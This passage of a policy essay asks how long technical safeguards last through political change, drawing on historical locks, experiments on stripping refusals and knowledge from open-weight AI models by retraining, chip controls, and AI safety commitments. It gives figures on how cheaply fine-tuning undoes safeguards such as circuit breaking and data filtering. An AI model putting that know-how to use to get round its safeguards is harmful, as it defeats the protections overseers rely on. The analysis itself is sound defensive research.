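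Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) the US Supreme Court found the rescission "arbitrary and capricious". NHTSA had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. It had also been too quick to assume that people would detach the belts, since many might leave them on out of inertia. By law, the agency had to give good reasons for revoking a safety standard, just as it did for establishing one. Four justices disagreed with part of this reasoning and thought a change of administration was "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reappraising a rule, but they agreed that the agency could not ignore the airbag option.

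The Court left NHTSA free to rescind the rule again with a better explanation. Instead, the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a new version in 1984. According to a Justice Department brief, it was phased in over four years from 1 September 1986, five years after the original starting date. The new rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed strict enough seat-belt laws by April 1989. Many states passed belt laws, but too few met the conditions, so the rule remained in force.

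In 1991 Congress passed a statute requiring airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. Several manufacturers were already selling them as standard equipment, so the statute faced much less opposition than the 1977 rule. The requirement survived because NHTSA could change the details after early airbags opened hard enough to kill dozens of children and small adults. The agency let manufacturers reduce the force in 1997 and let some owners install an off switch from 1998.

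These cases don't prove that rules last longer than devices. The interlock existed only because a rule required it, and *State Farm* could not have saved it, because Congress can ban a device without giving a court reasons. Agencies do have to give reasons, so the ruling makes it harder for a new administration to repeal their rules quickly. It doesn't protect Executive Order 14409, on voluntary AI testing, because courts do not apply this requirement to a president's own orders.

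### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration estimated that the limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to a year. President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions in two stages by November. No physical obstacle slowed him, because the American commitments consisted of waivers and signatures.

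Iran had met much of its side of the nuclear deal by physically altering its equipment and facilities. It stayed within the deal's limits for about a year after the United States withdrew, then broke them in stages while pressing the Europeans for economic help.

| What Iran did under the deal | What happened after the US exit | Delay after the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia | Russia kept it, but Iran's new stock passed the deal's limit in July 2019 | 14 months |
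| Removed about 13,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and stored them | Iran began reinstalling dismantled groups of advanced machines in September 2019 | 16 months |
| Accepted extra inspections and cameras | Iran ended the extra access in February 2021 | 33 months |
| Removed the core of the Arak reactor and filled its openings with concrete | Iran never put a core of the old design into service | Not reversed |

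Iran could not get back the uranium it exported under the 2015 nuclear deal, but it kept centrifuges, ore and trained staff, so it could make more. By May 2025 it had over nine tonnes of enriched uranium, including about 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, far closer to weapons grade than anything it had before the deal. Similarly, an AI developer that deleted a dangerous model but kept the training data and computers could train another.

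The centrifuges were even easier to bring back because they were stored at the same site. Iran had insisted on keeping them, and the deal let it use the older ones as spares.

Accounts differ on how final the change to Iran's Arak reactor was. As first designed, the reactor could have produced enough plutonium for a bomb or two each year. Iran had to disable its calandria, the vessel of tubes that holds the fuel. US Secretary of State John Kerry said in January 2016 that the calandria would be "filled with concrete and destroyed", according to Al-Monitor (2016). The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (2016), reported only that Iran had removed the vessel and filled its openings with concrete, and that inspectors had verified it was unusable for any future nuclear purpose. A later IAEA report added that the vessel was still in Iran.

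Three years later, Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said on television that Iran had secretly bought replacement tubes before pouring the concrete (MEMRI, *Iran's Nuclear Chief Salehi*, 2019). According to Radio Farda, he said that only he and Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had known. Salehi was defending himself against hardliners who accused him of giving away the reactor, so he had reason to exaggerate. Still, his story is plausible for a government that expected its partners to break their word. A party that doubts the other side's promise will try to make its own concessions easy to undo, and inspectors who check only the disabled part will miss any replacement.

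Iran carried on with the safer redesign that the deal called for instead of using the tubes to restore the old design. By December 2019 it had completed 20 of the 52 systems the reactor needed, according to AFP's *Iran's Arak reactor secondary circuit goes online* (2019). NTI's *Arak Nuclear Complex* records that the redesign was still under way when Israeli air strikes damaged the site in June 2025. The concrete is probably only part of the reason Iran did not restore the old design. Iran already had a faster route to bomb material through its centrifuges, so it had little reason to pursue a second one.

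Inspections were the easiest measure to end, since Iran only had to refuse entry and take down cameras, yet they outlasted the limits on uranium and centrifuges. They cost only about €9.2 million a year, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA issues first Iran verification report*. Iran's parliament ordered an end to the inspectors' extra access in December 2020, after assassins killed a leading nuclear scientist. Iran could have readmitted the inspectors at any time, but they would have missed what it built while they were away.

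### Apple's encryption in Britain

Unlike Iran, which controlled every lock on its territory, Apple designed one that it could not open itself. Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's online storage service, iCloud, keeps the encryption keys on the user's devices. According to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, Apple therefore cannot read the content even when it receives a lawful request.

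In January 2025 the British government secretly served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order to keep the ability to hand over data. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* traces the power to section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A Conservative government had passed that act, and the Labour government elected in 2024 used it. The order covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

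On 21 February 2025, Apple stopped letting new British users turn on the encryption setting instead of building a way into the encrypted accounts. It therefore keeps the keys to most of these users' iCloud data and can answer a warrant for it. Lessig described this kind of government power over software, which took about a month to work in this case.

Tsai (2026), in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK*, quotes Apple's support page, which says the company cannot disable the encryption setting for people who had already turned it on. Apple plans to give these users a period in which to disable it themselves if they want to keep their iCloud accounts. In September 2026, 19 months after the withdrawal, Tsai was still wondering whether Apple would lock out anyone who refused. Apple could still deny the setting to new users and threaten to close the accounts of existing users who kept it on.

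Apple is still challenging the notice. The tribunal that hears such cases dismissed its first challenge in October 2025, and Liberty (2026), a civil rights group, announced in August 2026 that Apple had filed a second. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the notice existed, which ministers had refused to do for almost two years. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tribunal will hear arguments in the first half of 2027 on whether the notice is lawful. If Apple wins, it can restore the setting almost as quickly as it withdrew it.

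Users wanted to keep this lock, but Britain could still stop its spread because only one company supplied it, and that company wanted to keep doing business in Britain.

### Software that slows diesel trucks

American diesel trucks had a technical lock that many drivers hated. Since 2010, nearly all new ones have sprayed diesel exhaust fluid, a mixture of urea and water, into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. To make sure drivers buy the fluid and refill the tank, the software cuts the engine's power if the fluid runs out or a sensor reports a fault, which the industry calls a derate. Broken sensors therefore also slowed trucks with full tanks. According to Dills, in *How truck and engine OEs might approach EPA's new DEF-derate guidance*, some faults could limit a truck to 5 miles per hour after as little as four hours.

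Under Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded to complaints by adopting milder derates for engines from the 2027 model year. In August 2025 the Trump administration offered similar relief for trucks and tractors already in use. EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid* page explains that the law does not let the agency order changes to vehicles people already own. The agency therefore issued voluntary guidance and told manufacturers that software following it would need no separate approval.

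Manufacturers had little reason to refuse, because their customers wanted the change. By July 2026, according to the EPA's timeline, they had made new software available for more than a million engines (EPA, 2026). Farmers could get up to 100 hours to deal with a fault that had previously idled a machine after four hours. In March the EPA had also told manufacturers they could remove the sensors that check the quality of diesel exhaust fluid and rely on exhaust sensors instead.

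EPA's next step, the *Proposed Rule* (2026) published in July, would remove the lock from new engines altogether by replacing derates with a warning light or sound. The agency also asked whether manufacturers should be able to do the same for vehicles already on the road. In mid-November, fleets were still waiting for a final rule (Clark, 2026, *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*).

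EPA expects its whole package, which also shortens the Biden rule's warranties, to keep almost 90 per cent of that rule's projected pollution cuts. *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), filed by the environmental group NRDC and seven others, objects that EPA never estimated how many drivers would stop using the fluid. An engine without it can emit up to 100 times as much nitrogen oxide. The groups calculate that if 2 per cent of heavy road vehicles ran without the fluid, the extra pollution would cause between 16,200 and 37,300 early deaths by 2055.

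Nobody knows whether 2 per cent is too high or too low. The law firm Van Ness Feldman notes an industry warning that removing the fluid from the system entirely could wreck equipment, which would give owners a reason to keep filling the tank. But the firm also says the federal government is pulling back more broadly from enforcing the rules against tampering, so owners who bypass the system have less to fear.

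The proposal leaves the numerical limit on nitrogen oxides unchanged, so a count of repealed standards would miss this weakening through software updates. Opponents can use *State Farm* to challenge a final rule for new engines, and their comments already call the agency's reasoning arbitrary and capricious. The agency issued the 2025 guidance, which first affected trucks already on the road, without the public comment period that such a rule requires.

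### Ethereum's 2016 fork

Ethereum is a network with no single owner, so it should be harder to command than a truck maker. Thousands of computers keep the same record of payments and run the same programs. In the spring of 2016, about 11,000 people put ether, the network's currency, into an investment fund called The DAO, whose holdings were worth about $150 million. The fund was a program on Ethereum, and under its terms the code took precedence over any description of it in words.

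On 17 June someone used a flaw in the program to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, into a separate account. The fund's rules froze the money there for several weeks. Some users argued that the withdrawal was valid because the code had allowed it, but Ethereum's leading developers wrote a new version of the network's software that would transfer the ether to an account where investors could reclaim it.

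Owners of ether voted on the plan in proportion to their holdings. About 87 per cent of the votes were in favour, but the votes represented less than 6 per cent of all ether. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most operators switched to the new version. A minority kept running the old version, which left the money with the thief and survives as a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

Ethereum's operators had always been able to override the code if enough of them agreed, but they seldom do. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled code that hundreds of accounts relied on, freezing more than 500,000 ether worth about $150 million. The owners proposed a rescue similar to the one for The DAO, but ether holders voted against it in April 2018 and the operators never made the change. The DAO had held about 14 per cent of all ether, so many more people stood to lose if its code was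 not overridden. Spreading control among thousands of operators made an override harder, but could not prevent one that most of them wanted.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Some locks have lasted for decades. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear bombs on the aircraft of European allies, in some cases with a single American soldier on guard. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks prevent a weapon from arming unless someone enters a code, and later versions disable it after too many wrong attempts.

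Some commanders worried that the locks would delay them in a war, but every president since Kennedy has kept them. During the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, plotters used the air base at Incirlik, where the United States was thought to keep about 50 nuclear bombs. The Turkish authorities arrested the base commander. The episode shows why a president would want the locks, but it did not test their strength, because there is no evidence that anyone tried to unlock the bombs.

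The locks have never had to restrain a president. They stop other people from using the weapons and leave the president's own power intact, so each new president benefits from them and has no reason to remove them.

Military officers had less reason to want such controls, and one of the controls may have been ineffective for years. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the Air Force kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros so that nothing would slow a launch. If he was right, every launch crew could open the lock, and presidents controlled it only on paper. The Air Force has denied his claim.

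Soviet nuclear locks faced a harder test in Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range warheads were on Ukrainian territory, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine had its own missile factories and nuclear scientists, and some Western analysts thought it could have replaced the controls within a year or two. The locks gave the governments time to negotiate, and Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons in return for nuclear fuel, money and security assurances. The last warheads left in 1996.

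### Catalytic converters and unleaded petrol

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required such large cuts in car pollution that manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to most new American cars from the 1975 model year. Because lead ruins the catalyst, the EPA made large filling stations sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. Cars with converters had filler openings too narrow for the nozzles used for leaded petrol.

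Under pressure, Congress and EPA postponed the legal limits on exhaust several times during the 1970s, but the converters stayed. In 1981 the Reagan administration, which was then rescinding the passive-restraint rule, also considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol, but it tightened them in 1982. In 1985 EPA ordered a further cut of about 90 per cent, and Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

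This result came about partly because drivers and refiners had come to depend on unleaded petrol. About half the petrol sold in 1982 was already unleaded, and the share grew each year as people replaced old cars. A government that took unleaded petrol off the market would have ruined the converters in tens of millions of cars, and refiners that had invested in making unleaded petrol would have objected. Growing evidence that lead from petrol was harming children also influenced the decision.

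The filler opening itself was a poor lock, because drivers could widen it or use a funnel. Leaded petrol was a few cents cheaper, and EPA surveys in the early 1980s found that more than a tenth of the drivers whose cars needed unleaded were using leaded. The commitment survived because most drivers did not bother to cheat, and each one who did damaged only one car.

### What separates the locks that lasted

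A lock's survival is easier to predict from whether the people able to remove it would be worse off without it than from whether it is hardware or software. The seat-belt interlock was hardware, and it lasted 14 months as a requirement. Without the locks on them, presidents would lose control of nuclear weapons, and without the locks on their cars, owners would have lost their catalytic converters. Drivers who hated the interlock and truckers who hated derates expected to gain from removal. Manufacturers had strong reasons to side with these customers.

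| Lock | Who could remove it | How long removal took | Main cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Congress, for new cars; owners, for their own | 14 months after it became compulsory | A clause in a bill |
| Apple's optional encryption | Apple, for new users | About a month after the notice | Weaker security for British users |
| Diesel derates | Manufacturers, with EPA's approval | 11 months to offer milder software for over a million engines | New software, and probably more pollution |
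| Ethereum's final code | Most of the network's operators | 33 days | A split in the network |
| Nuclear weapon locks | The president and the armed forces | Not removed since 1962 | Loss of central control |
| Catalytic converters | Manufacturers, if the law allowed it | Not removed since 1975 | Dirtier air and redesigned engines |

False alarms increased opposition to two of the locks that failed. Drivers who had done nothing wrong found that their car would not start because of a bag of shopping on the seat, or that their truck slowed because of a broken sensor. The catalytic converter serves the same purpose as the diesel system but needs no attention from the driver. An AI safeguard that often refuses harmless requests will also make enemies, who will be ready to help a government that wants to remove it.

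By this reasoning, an AI safeguard is more likely to last if the controller needs it. A government of any party would probably want to keep a lock that stops foreign spies or its own junior staff from misusing a model. A block that stops the government itself from using the model for mass surveillance resembles the interlock, because its main user wants it gone. Dependence could protect that block, but only if removing it would break something else the government needed.

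Irreversible steps are a separate group because they can hold even when the controller wants to undo them. The best example here is the concrete poured into the core of Iran's Arak reactor, though it was never fully tested. The uranium Iran sent to Russia shows the limit of such steps, since Iran could still make more.

These findings come from cases chosen because people remember them, and anyone who knows an outcome can find a reason for it. The nuclear locks and the converters are included because they survived. No president is known to have tried to get rid of either, although the 1981 dispute over lead came close to a challenge. Locks that nobody objected to leave little history, as do bypasses that stay secret. The share of failures in the table therefore cannot be used to estimate how often technical locks fail.

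The political changes also differ in kind. A new president took the United States out of the Iran deal and sped up the relaxation of the diesel rules, but public anger ended the interlock, and a theft led to the Ethereum fork. With so few cases and so many possible causes, the idea that self-interest protects a lock is at best a plausible hypothesis. To test it, researchers could list every device that regulators made compulsory in one decade, record in advance who would gain from removing each one, and count how many were still working after each change of government.

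## Experiments on removing safeguards from AI models and chips

AI researchers can attack a safeguard themselves and record how much computing it takes to remove, whereas historians can judge a car lock or a disabled reactor only by what people happened to do to it. Most of the AI experiments concern open-weight models, because an attacker can work on a private copy that the developer cannot monitor.

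Further training can strip the refusals out of an open-weight model, often at very little cost. Users can also trivially disable the filters around a model when they run it on their own machines, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Researchers have therefore turned to the model's knowledge. Knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), so the best approach may be to avoid training the model on it.

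### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing text related to biological weapons before this stage. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on the unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a second program late in training to keep harmless documents that the word list would have removed. Even with that program, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

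The comparison models were unfiltered but had a safeguard called circuit breaking, which developers add after pretraining to scramble a model's internal handling of dangerous topics. All the models answered questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The researchers first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original version.

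Before any tampering, the two approaches performed about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and the filtered models did slightly better when they had to judge each answer separately, where they scored no better than chance. Neither approach had more than a minor effect on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The safeguards differed in how well they withstood retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards. Harmless retraining on unrelated text also quickly weakened circuit breaking, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. A company that adapts a model to its own business could therefore accidentally remove a safeguard like circuit breaking.

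Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in a request or the model finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could read the information directly, so the model might add little.

Filtering also does not seem to prevent bad tendencies that do not depend on a narrow set of facts, such as producing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests. A filter might still keep a model from knowing virology under a new government, but it could not enforce a rule against mass surveillance, because matching names to addresses takes only ordinary skills. The limits in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense were mostly on uses that need no specialized knowledge.

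#### What the retraining would cost

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that a few thousand more would cost little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100.

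Their estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting it could be the main obstacle, since the research dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make. That might stop an individual, but a government with its own biodefence laboratories would have the money and the experts.

### Newer results on filtering

Three studies from 2026 tried to make the filtering of training data more precise or more durable. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents only reduced medical ability to that of an unfiltered model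 trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The token-filtered model lost a little ability in biology, with no detectable loss in subjects further from medicine.

Restoring the medical ability took 13 times as much retraining as undoing a common "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model ignorant of a subject can still recognise questions it should refuse. Models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions better than models trained on unfiltered data.

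Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with periodic steps during pretraining that made the model worse at medical text. Their model with about 1 billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three in their smallest model to a factor of 20 in their largest. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about a ten-thousandth of the model's original training text.

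The least encouraging result concerns protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins instead of words and whose weights developers usually release. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models without viral proteins, which weakened them on viruses and left their other abilities almost intact. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, and about $15 for one with 650 million. Most of the relevant data is public, so an attacker would not face the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues hoped for.

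Maiwald and colleagues think the cost of removing safeguards could become substantial for much larger models. If it rose in proportion to model size, which is only a guess, it would reach up to about $80,000 for a model with 3 trillion parameters, which any government could afford.

The studies used different subjects and definitions of recovery, so their token counts cannot be ranked against each other. The counts should also be treated as upper limits, because a more skilful attacker might need fewer tokens. The studies all found that filtering outlasts safeguards added later and has a larger effect on bigger models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly ranks filtering among the most durable defences for open weights, but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

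### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, tried removing training data for a model hundreds of times larger than those in the experiments. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, builds on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in two later stages of training and removed it from both, without repeating the original pretraining.

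Moonshot then tested the model on real, recently disclosed flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores, all from the company's in-house test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

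The cuts removed 9.5 percentage points, but the rest of the new training had added much more, so anyone who downloads the released model gets one far better at hacking than K3. None of these scores measures how much retraining would restore the lost points.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). By its own figures it succeeded, because the version with its full hacking ability would have beaten DeepSeek's open model and the released version did not. But the promise is relative to other models, so if rivals release stronger hacking models next year, Moonshot could release one too and still keep its word. The company also had reason to think its government would approve, because a week earlier China had proposed a ban on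 exporting AI technology that generates malware.

### Controls built into chips

Some researchers propose putting the controls in advanced chips because they are much harder to copy than model weights. The three main proposals are at different stages of development.

| Control | What it does | How far it has got | What a successor in charge could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Shows roughly where a chip is | Nvidia has built optional software | Stop checking, or ignore the results |
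| Renewable licence | Stops or slows a chip when its licence runs out | A proposal for AI chips; Intel has sold processors with features that a licence unlocks | Issue permanent licences, or refuse them to opponents |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Checks a chip's work against agreed rules inside a sealed unit | A concept in 2025 | Change the rules, with enough of the keys |

#### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

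The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions by way of other countries. One way to detect this is to time a signal. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes a time t and the speed of light is c, the distance d between them must satisfy

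d ≤ ct/2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network can also cause the delay. The check works only if the key stays secret, and a smuggled chip that fails the check will keep working unless someone acts.

In December 2025 it emerged that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built tracking software of this kind for customers who choose to install it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, nevertheless opposed compulsory tracking as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking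 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism need not be in the chip, because the definition quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) also covers periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman warns that inspections on a predictable schedule would give smugglers time to move the evidence.

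This choice affects how well the law would work under a successor who opposed it. A later secretary could make an audit programme ineffective by sending few inspectors. A signalling system would be cheaper to keep running, but someone would still have to check the results and punish violations.

The act was not yet law by early December 2026, but negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

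#### Licences and kill switches

A renewable licence goes further than a location check. The chip tracks how much work it has done or how much time has passed, and it stops or slows down unless it receives a new licence signed with the right key. Most safety rules lapse if a new government neglects them, but neglecting these licences would stop or slow the chips, so a new government that wanted them to run freely would have to act.

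That would not be difficult for a successor who held the keys. If every licence lasted 90 days, a government that took office on 20 January could put new terms on every chip by 20 April. It could drop a testing requirement, or renew licences only for companies that supported it. It could also issue permanent licences, which a later government could not recall if the chips no longer had to request new ones.

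Nvidia objects to any built-in kill switch, a feature that lets someone disable a chip remotely. In August 2025, days after Chinese regulators had questioned the company about suspected backdoors, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should not have them. He argued that such a switch would give hackers and hostile governments a permanent flaw to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. He distinguished kill switches from optional software that the owner controls.

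Nvidia sells chips around the world, so it has a commercial reason to make this objection. The security argument is still serious, and changes of government strengthen it, because the people who design a kill switch cannot choose who will control it in ten years. The objection also applies to renewable licences, since a chip that stops when nobody renews its licence has a kill switch. It applies much less to a check that only reports a chip's location.

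#### Flexible guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, proposes a more general system. A small supervising processor would sit with each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor its instructions and data. It could limit the size of a training run, enforce a licence, or prove to a foreign government, without revealing the owner's secrets, that the chip had followed a treaty. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses ways to build the system, including new chips, retrofitted hardware and changes to existing software.

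*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) still described these guarantees as conceptual and recommended pursuing simpler licences in parallel. Nobody can test attacks on a design that hasn't been built, so any estimate of how much it would take to defeat one is a guess.

"Flexible" means that the rules can change after the chips have been sold. Regulators need this because the dangers will change, but a new government could take over the power to change the rules. Splitting the keys among several countries would guard against that, but it would also let one hostile government block improvements.

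### Whose cost the experiments measure

The retraining experiments measure how hard it is to remove safeguards for an outsider who has the weights but no help from the developer. They are good evidence about criminals, hobbyists and foreign governments, but a government that can command the developer could order it to remove the safeguards instead. In terms of the conditions for technical durability set out earlier, filtering makes a changed copy harder to produce but doesn't make the controller harder to command.

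Such a government could order the developer to train its next model without the filter. This would slightly reduce the computing needed, by up to 1 per cent in the case of *Deep Ignorance*. Training a large model can take months, much longer than switching off a classifier, and many employees would know about the change. But developers replace their models so often that a successor government could wait for the next one.

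Sometimes a model without the safeguards would be available immediately. Moonshot trained a version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts to measure their effect. If it kept that version, anyone with power over the company could get the stronger hacking model by asking for the file. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that would make keeping such a version routine. The developer confines a dangerous ability to a small part of the network, removes that part before public release, and keeps the complete model for trusted users, a group that a later government could redefine.

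A filter would slow down a future government only if the developer kept no unfiltered version. Few developers are likely to do this voluntarily, because their own researchers and legitimate customers, such as vaccine laboratories, would lose a useful tool.

### Released and hosted models

Nobody can recall a released model, while the developer of a hosted one can change it overnight, in either direction.

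| What happens | Released model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| A new government wants the safeguard gone | It retrains a copy, or uses one that somebody else has retrained | It gets the operator to change a setting or replace the model |
| A new government wants a stronger safeguard | It cannot reach the copies people already have | The operator can add one at once |
| The developer resists | Existing copies are unaffected | The change may have to wait for a court or another supplier |
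| The developer closes down | Copies keep working | The service ends |

Constantin reported that Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's full weights by 4 November 2026. Every downloaded copy will keep the effect of the cuts until its holder retrains it, whatever happens to the company or to China's policy. No government will be able to reduce the hacking ability that remains in those copies. A filter is one of the few safeguards that stay in a model after release, but the developer can't correct it in copies that people have already downloaded.

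Hosting a model protects its safeguards much better against outsiders than against whoever controls the operator. This applies to OpenAI's cloud-only deployment for the Department of Defense. Filtering the training data could give the operator finer control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a hosted model without dangerous knowledge and let trusted users consult a separate database. Removing or restoring that safeguard would then take one change to the list of users.

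If one government has a hosted model's safeguards switched off, a later government can have them switched back on, which limits the harm to what users did in between. The harm is not limited in this way if the earlier government had the model's weights published.

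## The record of AI safety commitments from 2023 to 2026

Governments made few formal commitments on advanced AI before 2023, but several of those commitments have already come under a government that did not want them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) compares a handful of American, European and Canadian cases and concludes that "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts". It describes executive protections as quick to introduce and, where they give people a way to challenge a decision, easy to revoke, and statutory protections as slow to introduce but durable.

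The table lists the main commitments that governments and companies made or changed between 2023 and 2026.

| Form | Commitment | Political event it met | Status in December 2026 | How it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Trump's return, January 2025 | Revoked | Trump revoked it on his first day |
| Executive memorandum | US rules on agencies' own AI (March 2024) | The same | Replaced | The April 2025 version dropped two of the protections |
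| Agency rule | US chip diffusion rule (January 2025) | The same | Never enforced | The Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025 |
| Institute without a statute | US AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | The same | Operating | New name and mission, June 2025 |
| Institute without a statute | UK AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | Labour's election win, July 2024 | Operating | New name and narrower focus, February 2025 |
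| Executive directive | Canada's rules on automated decisions (2019) | A new prime minister, March 2025 | In force | Revised several times |
| Bill | Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (2022) | Suspension of Parliament, January 2025 | Dead | It lapsed before a final vote |
| Statute | California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Federal preemption drive | In force | None |
| Statute | New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | Federal preemption drive | Duties start in January 2027 | Weakened in a deal with the governor |
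| Statute | Colorado's AI Act (May 2024) | Lawsuits and industry pressure | Replaced | Delayed in 2025, rewritten in May 2026 |
| Statute | EU AI Act (2024) | New Parliament and Commission, 2024 | Partly in effect | Some duties postponed to December 2027 |
| Company policy | Google's pledge not to build AI weapons (2018) | Trump's return | Dropped | Google rewrote its principles in February 2025 |
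| Company policy | Anthropic's promise to pause alone if necessary (2023) | Growing competition | Dropped | The board approved a new policy in February 2026 |

### What outlived Biden's order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government about their largest models and the results of their safety tests. Starting in January 2024, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office. Trump repealed the order, as the Republican platform had promised, and the reporting duty ended after about a year.

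Revoking Biden's AI order did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under it. Three days later, Trump ordered agencies to review that work and suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy. But companies could keep using the guidance on generative AI risks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published in July 2024, even if the government withdrew it.

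In 2024, the White House budget office had also issued a memorandum on agencies' own use of AI. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, it entitled people affected by an AI-assisted decision to notice, a way to opt out, human review and an appeal. The Trump administration's replacement of April 2025 kept the appeal, human oversight and the public inventories of AI systems that agencies had to compile, but removed the notice and the opt-out.

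The inventories had stronger backing than the notice requirement. Trump himself had ordered them in December 2020, and two years later Congress required them by law for five years. They also help any administration keep track of the AI that agencies use. Notice mainly helps people who may want to complain about the government, so a new administration had less reason to keep it, and no statute prevented its removal.

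#### The AI Safety Institute

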